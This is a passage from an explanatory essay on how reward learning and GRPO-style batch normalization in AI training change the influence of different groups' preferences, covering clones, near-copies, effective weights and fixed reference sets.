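| 30 | $r, a, f$ | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | $a, r, f$ | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | $a, f, r$ | −2 | −3 |
| 30 | $f, r, a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all 100 | | 5 | −10 |

The copy gives 15 annotators 50% more influence over the choice between $r$ and $a$ and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Here, an annotator's preference between $r$ and $a$ gains strength only if they rank $f$ between the two, whereas normalization by range or standard deviation multiplies all of a person's preferences by the same factor. It also doesn't matter here how bad the added response is, though it can under range normalization.

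The result can change without any copying. If $f$ makes up a share $q$ of the comparison set, the average win rate of $r$ minus that of $a$ is

$$0.1 - 0.25\,q$$

so $a$ overtakes $r$ once food makes up more than 40% of the responses. A model that writes about food half the time has the same effect as a duplicate.

This can easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, with differences in wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the comparison set depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want.

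Training can then magnify a small difference in scores. In the usual setup, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the model producing $y$ rather than $z$ by $e^{\beta(\text{score}(y)-\text{score}(z))}$, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If $\beta$ is 50, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148.

### A third color, and two other rules

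Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested whether a losing option could change a trained model's output. They simulated people with favorite colors and used 2,048 of their comparisons to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a color. Two fifths of the people preferred red to blue, and the rest preferred blue. With only these two colors in the data, the trained model's output was almost always blue. When the researchers added green to the data, which everyone ranked just below red, the output was almost always red.

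Green is a clone of red in Tideman's sense, and it helped red, as clones can under the Borda rule. Red's supporters now ranked red two places above blue, while blue's supporters still ranked blue only one place above red.

A different training method gave blue both times. It approximates a maximal lottery, which is a random choice among the options, with probabilities set so that no other random choice would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always selects it, so $r$ would win in the Paris example however many copies of $f$ there were. But with two options, a maximal lottery follows the majority, so it would not help the students who need Pell Grants. The experiment also used one-word answers and simulated people, which is very different from having annotators read paragraphs.

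Halpern and colleagues note that many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting to those choices also changes the rule, perhaps unintentionally, to Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. This also keeps $r$ in first place, but it doesn't protect against copies in general. If majorities prefer romance to art, art to food and food to romance, all three are tied with one win each. Adding a copy of food gives art a second win.

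### Counting near-copies once

Procaccia and colleagues define a standard for reward learning that resembles independence of clones. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance with an embedding, a list of numbers that captures a text's meaning. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as we like, and the two near-copies receive almost the same score. The definition assumes there is enough data to reflect how often annotators really prefer each response, because with less data a near-copy could provide useful information.

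Adding even an exact copy of one response can change which other response the standard fit scores highest. The proof uses three types of annotators, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose preferences between three responses rotate as the villagers' did. Copying the response with the lowest average win rate switches the top score between the other two. A developer could merge exact copies before training, but generated texts are rarely identical.

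The proposed repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. The paper illustrates this with responses at three corners of a square and a fourth response added near one of them.

| Position of the response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
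| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of its weight from the original response. Together, the two have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, because the copy is closer to the middle of the square. This increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original. The repaired fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate. In the example with $r$, $a$ and $f$, if $f$ and its copy shared the one-third weight that $f$ had before, $r$ would lead again by 0.55 to 0.533.

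Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if annotators value similar responses similarly. They also show that it approximates the fit that would result if annotators had compared every possible response in the space. In this respect it resembles broad normalization. Somebody therefore has to decide which responses the space includes. Near-copies no longer have much effect, but a response in an otherwise empty part of the space can still gain a large weight and change the scores of the others.

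The paper tests the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

Both datasets contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions. The first covered these three topics, and the second added restaurants, a near-copy of food. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art in the second. The scores from the weighted fit hardly changed between the datasets.

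The average win rates predict the first of these results. If the simulated annotators always followed their stated interests, romance would lead art by 0.533 to 0.5 without restaurants, but adding restaurants would put art ahead by 0.55 to 0.5.

Procaccia and colleagues caution that they designed this test to show a case where clones cause trouble, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are. Ordinary responses to the prompt might not divide so neatly into topics. The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but in practice each response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first, which would give each group more comparisons, but some groups could still be near-copies of each other. Other ways of weighting the responses might work better.

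### Choosing one response out of several

Near-copies cause a different problem when annotators pick their favorite from three or more responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favorite pet when half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half the people should still choose "dog". But under the standard model of choice, a new option takes the same proportion of support from all the others, so three options with equal scores would each get a third.

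Fitting this model to real choices can produce scores that reverse the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and the set contains two of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses get 30% of the choices each, so the less popular one gets the highest score with 40%. This is vote splitting, as in Tideman's class election. Here copying hurts the kind of response that is copied, whereas copying $f$ in the pairwise example mainly affected the contest between $r$ and $a$.

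Xu and colleagues work out when this happens if a model generates each set of $n$ responses at random. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that it generates the popular kind. Among sets that contain both kinds, the popular kind takes up an average share of

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta^n-(1-\zeta)^n}$$

If the share of people who like the popular kind is between one half and $F(\zeta)$, the trained model eventually produces only the unpopular kind. When annotators compare two responses, $F(\zeta)$ is always one half, so the majority wins. When they compare four and the model generates the popular kind 80% of the time, $F(\zeta)$ is 66%, so the popular kind loses even if 60% of people prefer it. Training can therefore go wrong because the model already tends to give most people what they want.

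Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Simulated annotators chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward function trained on choices from sets with one answer from each model correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. A reward function trained on choices from sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

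The paper suggests turning each choice from a longer list into several pairwise comparisons, but warns that this may have other flaws. The conversion would not fix this example if annotators named only their favorite answer. Of 100 annotators, 30 choose the concise answer over three informative ones, which gives it 90 wins. The other 70 each choose one informative answer over the concise one, which gives informative answers only 70 wins against it. Their remaining comparisons are between informative answers. If annotators ranked all four answers instead, informative ones would win by 210 to 90.

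Some training methods have trouble with near-copies even when annotators only compare pairs, because they treat the model's probability of writing a response as that response's score. In a simplified case from the paper, one idea can be phrased in 10 ways and another in 100, and 60% of people prefer the first. The trained model expresses the first idea only 13% of the time, because each of the 100 phrasings of the second gets its own share of the probability. Ideas that take longer to express usually have more possible phrasings, so this could also bias a model toward long responses.

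### When the responses don't differ on what matters

Similar responses can also leave out something an annotator cares about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the chatbot to affirm their religious beliefs, and others would prefer secular comfort. If every sampled response is secular, annotators can't show which they prefer by choosing among them.

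An annotator in this position keeps the weight by which normalization multiplies her utility differences. But when all the responses treat religion in the same way, religion contributes nothing to those differences, and no weight can make up for that. She still has a full vote on everything else. Suppose she values religious comfort at 10 units and brevity at 1. Among secular responses, she votes for the shortest, and the reward function learns only that she likes short responses. Range normalization over these responses would also miss her preference for religious comfort, and it would give her preference for brevity 11 times the weight it would have if the set also included a long secular response and a short religious one.

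Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that this happens in practice. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The responses varied along two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country differed widely. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and the range of those averages covered only 41% of people's scores.

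Generating more responses in the usual way did little to increase the variety of values. Sets of four responses from the same model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that expressed survival values 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably increase variety either. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival values, even though the instruction named no particular values.

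To measure the effect on training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset designed to capture disagreement about values. A judge based on GPT-4o labeled every comparison in favor of one chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained models on these labels and measured how often the judge thought a trained model's responses expressed the value better than the original model's. When the training responses came from ordinary sampling, models trained by adjusting their parameters won only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When one model had generated the training responses to differ from each other, those models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

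Every label in this experiment favored the same value, so even annotators who agreed completely could barely have changed the model by labeling ordinary responses. The judge agreed with human labels on 86% of test comparisons for one dimension and 78% for the other, but the experiment used the same judge in every condition, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The experiment does not measure how much influence a minority would have when annotators disagree, and nobody seems to have measured that directly yet. *MixDPO* (2026) uses both PRISM and the new dataset from Zhang and colleagues to study disagreement, but it compares training methods, not ways of choosing the responses.

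That dataset, Community Alignment, would be a good place to look. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same responses. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose from three responses that a model had generated to differ from one another and one default response from Meta's Llama model. Near-copies split votes when people choose one response out of four, but deliberately varying the responses should make this less of a problem.

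However, varying the responses changes how often each kind appears, which affects average win rates, so the comparison set is still not neutral. If food were a rare topic in descriptions of Paris, a developer who made it more common to increase diversity could push its share past 40%, the point at which art overtakes romance. With the instruction to represent diverse values, the model's output also determines which values are included and how many responses each one gets.

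## What does normalizing within a batch of AI outputs do to each group's weight?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training a language model on a reward function, also compares the model's outputs with each other. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the batch average. The score often combines several reward functions, such as one for correctness and one for length, and these could also represent different groups of people. If the method normalizes each function's scores within the batch before adding them, it is using variance normalization with the batch as the menu.

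### How GRPO scores a batch

Older methods train a second model to predict how well an output should score. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the batch average instead. The model samples $G$ outputs for a prompt, and a reward function gives each output $j$ a score $r_j$. The output's "advantage" is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

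Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how far the model can move in one step. (The "group" in GRPO is the batch of outputs, not a group of people.)

Four outputs that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do four outputs that score 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50. With a single signal, dividing by the standard deviation never changes how the outputs in a batch rank, but it makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. With several signals, the result also depends on whether the method normalizes before or after adding them.

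### Normalizing each signal first

Suppose the developer gives signal $i$ a weight of $w_i$, with the weights summing to one, and the signal's scores in the batch have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. Normalizing first gives output $j$ the advantage

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij}-\mu_i}{s_i}$$

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, show that training then behaves as if the developer had chosen the weights

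$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_k w_k/s_k}$$

This is the familiar effective weight multiplied by the stated weight and rescaled so that all the weights sum to one.

If two signals have equal stated weights and spreads of 0.1 and 0.4, their effective weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose these are the spreads over seven outputs, and the model then writes an eighth that scores 1.18 below average on the first signal. By the formula for one added option, the first signal's spread rises to 0.4. If the eighth output scores near the average on the second signal, that signal's spread stays at about 0.4, and both effective weights become about 0.5.

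One bad output can therefore reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose output $p$ is better than output $q$ by 0.1 on the first signal, and $q$ is better than $p$ by 0.2 on the second. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $p$ leads by 0.04. With equal weights, $q$ leads by 0.05. If the signals were Ana's and Ben's utilities, the eighth output would have the same effect on Ana's weight as $z$ had on Ben's.

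Rownak and colleagues also prove that if the largest spread is $\kappa$ times the smallest, each signal's effective weight is between $1/\kappa$ and $\kappa$ times its stated weight. The effective weights match the stated ones only if every signal with a positive weight has the same spread.

### Adding first and normalizing afterwards

The alternative is to add the weighted raw scores and then normalize the total. All signals then share one divisor, so their relative weights stay as stated and an extra output can't change the order of $p$ and $q$. With equal stated weights, $q$ beats $p$ in every batch.

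But the signal with the largest spread then does most to determine which outputs come out above average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a signal's influence by how strongly it correlates with the advantage. For uncorrelated signals with equal weights in a large batch, this correlation is

$$\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}}$$

If two uncorrelated signals have spreads of 0.1 and 0.4, their correlations with their sum are 0.24 and 0.97, so the first signal has little effect on training. Normalizing the signals before adding them would make both correlations 0.71.

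Researchers therefore use "distortion" for opposite things. Rownak and colleagues apply it to normalizing the signals before adding them, which changes how much one raw point on each signal is worth. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply it to adding the signals before normalizing, which changes how much influence each signal has on training. No method can avoid both effects when the signals' spreads differ.

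Whether to normalize first or add first depends on whether the raw units are comparable. Rownak and colleagues put their costs on a common scale beforehand, so it makes sense to preserve the stated weights. People's utilities have no common unit, so equal stated weights mean nothing by themselves, and this favors normalizing first. Ichihara and colleagues prove that normalizing first, unlike adding first, always keeps the ranking of outputs the same when one signal is multiplied by a positive constant.

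### What the experiments compare

Most of the experiments favor normalizing each reward before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. When the method added the rewards before normalizing, a small Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words so thoroughly that it answered in simple English.

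*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives another argument for separate normalization. Suppose a model writes two outputs, and each can pass or fail on two criteria. If one output fails both and the other passes one, their totals are 0 and 1. If the second output passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Adding the rewards before normalizing gives the same advantages in both cases, although the gap is twice as large in the second. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, so the advantages are twice as large in the second case. It then rescales the advantages across all the prompts in a training step to stop them from growing with the number of rewards.

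Girgis and colleagues studied training with constraints, in which an algorithm raises a constraint's weight whenever the model violates it too often. If the method adds the signals before normalizing them, raising one weight changes the shared divisor, which changes how much every other signal contributes. In a simple game where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, the signals' order of influence at one point differed from the order of their weights. Normalizing first avoids this, though they acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original objective.

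| Experiment | Measure | Adding first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, Japanese translation with Llama | how often an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, using software tools | average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, competition mathematics | accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems | 23.1% | 29.4% |
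| Girgis and colleagues, driving | overall score in real scenes, out of 1 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Girgis and colleagues, school mathematics | accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model | 73.1% | 88.7% |

In the last row, normalizing first also produced answers about twice as long, although the training rewarded short ones. In the AIME row, the untrained model scored 29.8%, but more than 90% of its answers exceeded the length limit. Normalizing first kept nearly all of that accuracy while bringing most answers within the limit.

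The case against separate normalization is more theoretical. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), from Alibaba, describes an AI agent that plans tasks on mobile phones and is trained with a reward for success minus a small penalty for wasted effort. The paper objects that GDPO would change the effective weights of the reward and the penalty and could change how attempts rank, as in the example with $p$ and $q$.

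Adding first has a related problem when every attempt in a batch succeeds. Only the effort penalty then varies. If its weight is $\lambda$ and attempt $j$ costs $e_j$, the advantage is

$$\frac{-\lambda(e_j-\bar e)}{\lambda s_e} = -\frac{e_j-\bar e}{s_e}$$

where $\bar e$ and $s_e$ are the average and spread of the costs. The small weight cancels out, so saving a little effort counts as much in this batch as succeeding does in others. The Alibaba team's remedy is to add first but not let the divisor fall below a fixed minimum in batches with high success rates. Compared with ordinary training, their full method shortened outputs by 32.5% at similar accuracy. Without the minimum, accuracy was lower. They did not test GDPO itself, so these results don't tell us whether it would have done worse.

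Rownak and colleagues tested both orders on a hybrid truck controller trained to minimize six quantities, including fuel use, battery aging and emissions. When they normalized first, the truck's battery finished up to 0.3 percentage points above its target range, and changing the stated weights had little effect on the truck's behavior. They trained each version only once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than their proof.

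All of these signals are technical objectives. Liu and colleagues' rewards measure correctness, format, length and bugs, although they write about aligning models with "human preferences". Rownak and colleagues use "preferences" to mean weights on a truck's costs. None of these experiments used one reward function for each group of people, but a developer could do so with the same formulas, and the effective weights would shift in the same way.

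Even among technical objectives, a stated weight can have less effect than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.5 and found little change in how often the model exceeded the length limit. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Changing the weight had a more predictable effect once they gave the length reward only to correct answers.

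### A menu that changes as the model learns

In the earlier examples, somebody changed the options by adding $z$ or withdrawing the park. In GRPO, the options are outputs of the model being trained, so they change as it learns. Suppose two groups of people have equal stated weights, and the spread of each group's scores is 0.4. Training then improves the model until nearly every output suits the first group, whose spread falls to 0.1 while the second group's stays at 0.4. The first group's effective weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although nobody decided to give it more influence, and small differences that it cares about may now outweigh larger ones that matter to the second group.

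With pass-or-fail scores, as with the two camps in the cloning example, the weight is lowest when the outputs are evenly divided and rises as the split becomes more uneven. After normalizing, passing and failing scores differ by 2 when 8 of 16 outputs pass, and by 4.1 when 15 pass. When all 16 pass, the spread is zero and the formula would divide by zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) follows the usual convention of giving every output an advantage of zero on that signal. A single failure can therefore move a group from no influence on the batch to more than twice the influence it would have in an evenly divided one.

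The number of outputs in a batch also affects the weights. With two outputs, normalizing each group's scores before combining them amounts to a weighted majority vote, as it does with any two options. With more outputs, the size of the differences in scores matters, but the measured spreads are noisy. If scores follow a normal distribution, the measured spread typically varies from batch to batch by about 42% of its average with four outputs, 18% with 16 and 10% with 48. Liu and colleagues used four outputs per prompt for tool use and 16 for mathematics, and Rownak and colleagues used 48 for the truck.

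Temperature, the setting that controls how random the outputs are, can also shift weight between groups. Lowering it might remove the rare outputs that one group finds terrible while leaving plenty of variety in what another group cares about. The spread of the first group's utilities would then shrink more than the second's, and the first group's weight would rise. A developer who lowered the temperature only to get more coherent text might cause this shift unintentionally.

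Batch size can determine whether minority views still appear in a model's outputs. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as real people. The reward was higher for answers that more people gave and lower for repeating another answer in the batch. In a batch of two, a repeated answer lowers both rewards equally, so subtracting the batch average cancels the penalty. Only popularity then affects training, and the model learns to give the majority's answer every time. In the experiment, this raised the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each output with what it adds to the whole batch's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

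Larger batches only partly solve this problem. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if people split 60 to 40 on a question, GRPO trains the model to give the majority's answer 80% of the time with batches of four and 73% with batches of eight. No batch size brings this below 70%. Gao and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, so the minority loses influence from subtracting the average, not from the effective weights. Unlike the papers on tools and trucks, this experiment concerns people's opinions, but it doesn't combine separate scores from different groups.

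### Comparing each group with its own history

A method from Apple replaces the statistics of the current batch with a longer record. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into groups with similar preferences and keep a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all the scores that outputs for group $p$ have received during training. Their method, P-GRPO, calculates the advantage as

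$$\tilde A_j = \frac{r_j-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. While a group has too few scores for a reliable estimate, the method uses batch statistics instead.

If the current batch has mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$, we can write this in terms of the ordinary GRPO advantage $A_j$:

$$\tilde A_j = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,A_j + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

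The first term keeps small differences small, and the second rewards a batch that scores better than usual for that group. Suppose a group's scores have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two outputs that score 0.25 and 0.35 get −1 and 1 under GRPO but only −0.25 and 0.25 under P-GRPO. If they score 0.5 and 0.6, GRPO again gives them −1 and 1, but P-GRPO gives them 1 and 1.5, so training with P-GRPO reinforces both.

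One unusual output also has much less effect on a long record. The output that raised the spread of a batch of eight from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise the spread of a thousand earlier scores only to 0.107. But the model still wrote everything in the record, including its early, worse attempts. If a group's scores improve greatly during training, that improvement widens the group's historical spread and so lowers its weight.

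P-GRPO concerns people's preferences, but each batch is for one kind of user, so it doesn't add different groups' scores for the same output. The model learns to answer different users differently, and the groups compete only for influence over a shared model. P-GRPO therefore doesn't settle whose preferences should win when everyone must accept the same answer.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to pick the next movie a person watched from four options. The test used real viewing histories and ten groups based on age, gender and occupation. P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. With random group labels, accuracy was 72.0%, which suggests that the groups matter. In another four-option comparison in the same paper, the improvement was smaller, from 63.8% to 65.8%.

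The evidence that P-GRPO treats groups more equally is weaker. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups fell only from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Keeping a single record for all users produced a smaller gap of 10.1 points, with an accuracy of 73.0%. Dividing users into 50 groups widened the gap to 26.9 points, probably because some groups had too little data.

Wang and colleagues also tested P-GRPO on writing reviews and describing music. AI judges preferred P-GRPO's book reviews to GRPO's 67% to 75% of the time, but its music descriptions only 50% to 56% of the time. The groups in the book test were star ratings, and another test used seven invented personalities, so these results are weaker evidence about differences between real people.

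To explain why minorities lose influence under GRPO, Wang and colleagues calculate the average size of the advantages for groups whose outputs pass at different rates. It is 1 for a group with a 50% pass rate but only 0.6 for groups with rates of 10% or 90%. However, P-GRPO gives the same figures if each batch's pass rate matches the group's history, so it can only make a difference when a batch is unusual for its group.

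P-GRPO's record keeps changing during training, so the weights can still drift, though more slowly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this drift in *Quark Medical Alignment*, where they train a medical chatbot. They measure each signal's mean and spread once, on the starting model's outputs, and then keep those values fixed.

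## Would a fixed reference set remove the power to manipulate?

The developers of the medical chatbot measured each signal's spread once and then kept it. A group of people could protect itself the same way by choosing a reference set $R$ in advance, measuring each person's spread over $R$, and using the resulting weights for every menu.

If we leave out the subtracted constants, the total for an option $x$ is then

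$$W(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)}{s_i(R)}$$

The menu does not appear in this formula, so adding, removing or cloning a menu option changes nobody's weight, and every other option keeps its total. If $y$ has the highest total and somebody adds $z$, the winner is either $y$ or $z$. This holds for any measure of spread, so cloning a menu option has no effect even under variance normalization.

The proof requires $R$ to stay the same when somebody thinks of a new option. If the group added every new proposal to $R$, inventing an option would shift the weights again. If the group keeps $R$ fixed, some options may score below 0 or above 1 under range normalization, but the scores can still be added up.

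Suppose Ana and Ben value $x$ at 10 and 0 respectively, $y$ at 4 and 8, $w$ at 0 and 10, and $z$ at 5 and −30. If $R$ contains only $x$, $y$ and $w$, the compromise $y$ wins with 1.2 points under range normalization, whether or not $z$ is on the menu. If $R$ also contains $z$, then $x$ beats $y$ by 1.75 to 1.35, even when $z$ is not on the menu. Fixing $R$ prevents later manipulation, but the original choice of $R$ can still decide the winner. Someone who wants to weaken Ben's influence only has to get $z$ into $R$ once, instead of proposing it each time the group decides something.

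### What should the set contain?

The reference set could be universal, containing every option that could ever arise. Dhillon and Mertens derive their rule for a single set of alternatives. Peitler and Schlag point out that this implicitly assumes menu independence, and that the resulting rule is range normalization over all possible alternatives.

Karni and Weymark also begin with one finite set, and their measure of strength of preference depends on what the set contains. Any option is exactly as good for Ben as some lottery between his best and worst outcomes in the set. The strength of his preference for $y$ over $x$ is the chance of the best outcome in $y$'s lottery minus the chance in $x$'s. If the set contains $x$, $y$ and $w$, this difference is 80 percentage points. Adding $z$ reduces it to 20 points, because $x$ is no longer the worst option and is now as good for Ben as a 75%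 chance of $w$ and a 25% chance of $z$.

A smaller set could contain only the outcomes that matter for the problem. *Relative utilitarianism under uncertainty* (Sprumont 2019) studies groups choosing between acts whose outcomes depend on facts nobody knows yet. Its rule scales each person's expected utility from 0 to 1 and adds the results. People's weights can depend on their beliefs, but not on how they value the outcomes. According to Peitler and Schlag, the 0 and 1 come from a set that the planner considers relevant, and Sprumont's axioms do not determine what belongs in it.

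*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes a third approach, which is to average each person's spread over all the menus that might arise. If $P(S)$ is the probability of facing menu $S$, the average is

$$\bar s_i = \sum_S P(S)\,s_i(S)$$

For variance normalization, the same average applies to the variances.

This approach gives Ana and Ben an answer between the two extremes. Suppose their menu always contains $x$, $y$ and $w$, and also contains $z$ with probability $p$. Ana's average range is 10 and Ben's is $10 + 30p$. Since $x$ overtakes $y$ only when Ben's spread is more than 4/3 of Ana's, $z$ changes the winner only if $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. Under variance normalization, the threshold is about 5%. The group then has to discuss how likely $z$ is to come up, which is at least partly a factual question, whereas it is hard to say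 what would settle whether $z$ is "relevant".

### Whose probabilities?

The probabilities in this average come from what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a fundamental prior, roughly the probabilities someone would start from before learning anything. They avoid current beliefs because these change as a person learns and makes decisions, which would change the weights. Someone might then choose one option knowing they would later wish they had chosen another, only because the weights had changed.

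Another reason for a group not to update the probabilities is that the chair influences what comes up. Suppose Ana's variance is 16 on a typical menu about parks and 1 on a typical menu about roads, while Ben's is 1 and 16. If the two subjects are equally likely, Ana and Ben have equal weights. If the chair then puts parks on the agenda nine times out of ten and the group updates its probabilities to match, Ana's average variance rises to 14.5 and Ben's falls to 2.5, so Ben has 2.4 times Ana's weight. P-GRPO's running record can drift similarly when the outputs change.

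People also start from different priors, so a group has to decide whose to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this difficulty is not specific to their method. They cite the philosopher John Broome, who showed that when people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences cannot be coherent and also respect every unanimous preference, so anyone who wants to aggregate preferences already has to assume a single set of probabilities. This answer is reasonable in theory, but in practice somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and that person can influence the weights.

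### Choosing the set to get a result

Peitler and Schlag object that a planner who could handpick Sprumont's relevant set for each problem could justify nearly any decision. Ana and Ben's case supports their objection. Let $t$ be worth −30 to Ana and 5 to Ben, the mirror image of $z$, and suppose neither $z$ nor $t$ is on the menu. If the planner adds only $z$ to the three menu options to form the relevant set, $x$ wins. If the planner adds only $t$, $w$ wins, and if the planner adds both or neither, $y$ wins.

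Manipulating the reference set is in some ways easier than manipulating the menu. An entry in the reference set does not have to be feasible, needs no sponsor, and can't backfire by winning. For example, adding an option worth 5 to Ana and 40 to Ben would lower Ben's weight by the same amount in either place, but the option would win if it were on the menu, whereas $x$ would win if the option were only in the reference set.

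Only some entries in the reference set give the planner this power. Under Sprumont's axiom of independence of inessential expansions, adding a comparable outcome to the set has no effect. The planner therefore can't change the result by adding moderate outcomes, and people who distrust the planner can concentrate on the extreme ones. Peitler and Schlag describe the axiom as equivalent to their own condition about comparable options.

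Peitler and Schlag say that in their own approach, the axioms determine the relevant set. But the axioms require only that the set contain all possible alternatives, and someone must still decide what counts as possible. In their example of a monopolist selling to students and adults, they include the results of any price at or above the cost of production. That choice is sensible, but a planner could argue for a narrower or wider one.

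A group can limit manipulation by choosing the reference set before it knows which issues will come up. A planner who expects to agree with Ben about half the time has little to gain from reducing Ben's weight, since Ben will be an ally as often as an opponent. This protection fails if the planner already knows who the opponents will be. In a village where landlords and tenants disagree about almost everything, a landlord could weaken tenants in every later decision by getting one outcome they dread into the reference set. Choosing early is therefore a good defense for groups whose alliances shift, but it could make matters worse for groups with a permanent divide.

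### Remote possibilities

Suppose two villagers, Gita and Hugo, have utilities from 0 to 10 for ordinary village decisions. If the government flooded the valley for a reservoir, Gita's utility would be −995 and Hugo's would be 5. Including the reservoir in the reference set makes Gita's range 1,005, while Hugo's stays at 10. Dividing each person's utilities by their range then gives Gita about a hundredth of Hugo's weight when the village chooses benches and streetlights.

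Gita keeps her full influence over the reservoir, where she most wants it, which one could call fair. But if the village never votes on a reservoir, she has given up her influence over everything else and gained nothing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the same problem for moral theories. They call a theory an "outlier" if it rates most options about equally good and a few extremely good or bad, and "bipolar" if it divides nearly all options into two levels. Range normalization gives bipolar theories far more power, which is why Sophie had to tell the murderer the truth under the broad version.

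Weighting possibilities by their likelihood greatly reduces the problem. If the reservoir makes up a millionth of the reference set, Gita's standard deviation rises only from 4 to 4.12, and her weight falls by 3%. But variance depends on squared distances, so it is still quite sensitive to rare disasters. If the reservoir makes up a thousandth of the set, her weight falls by 87%. Averaging the range over menus has a smaller effect. If every menu otherwise spans her ordinary range and one in a thousand includes the reservoir, her average range is 11 and her weight falls by 9%.

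Keeping the weights fixed can also cause problems when the group learns how much is at stake. A comment on the online post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives the example of total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. Someone who normalizes this theory while unsure how large the universe is will end up devoting almost all their efforts to it if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

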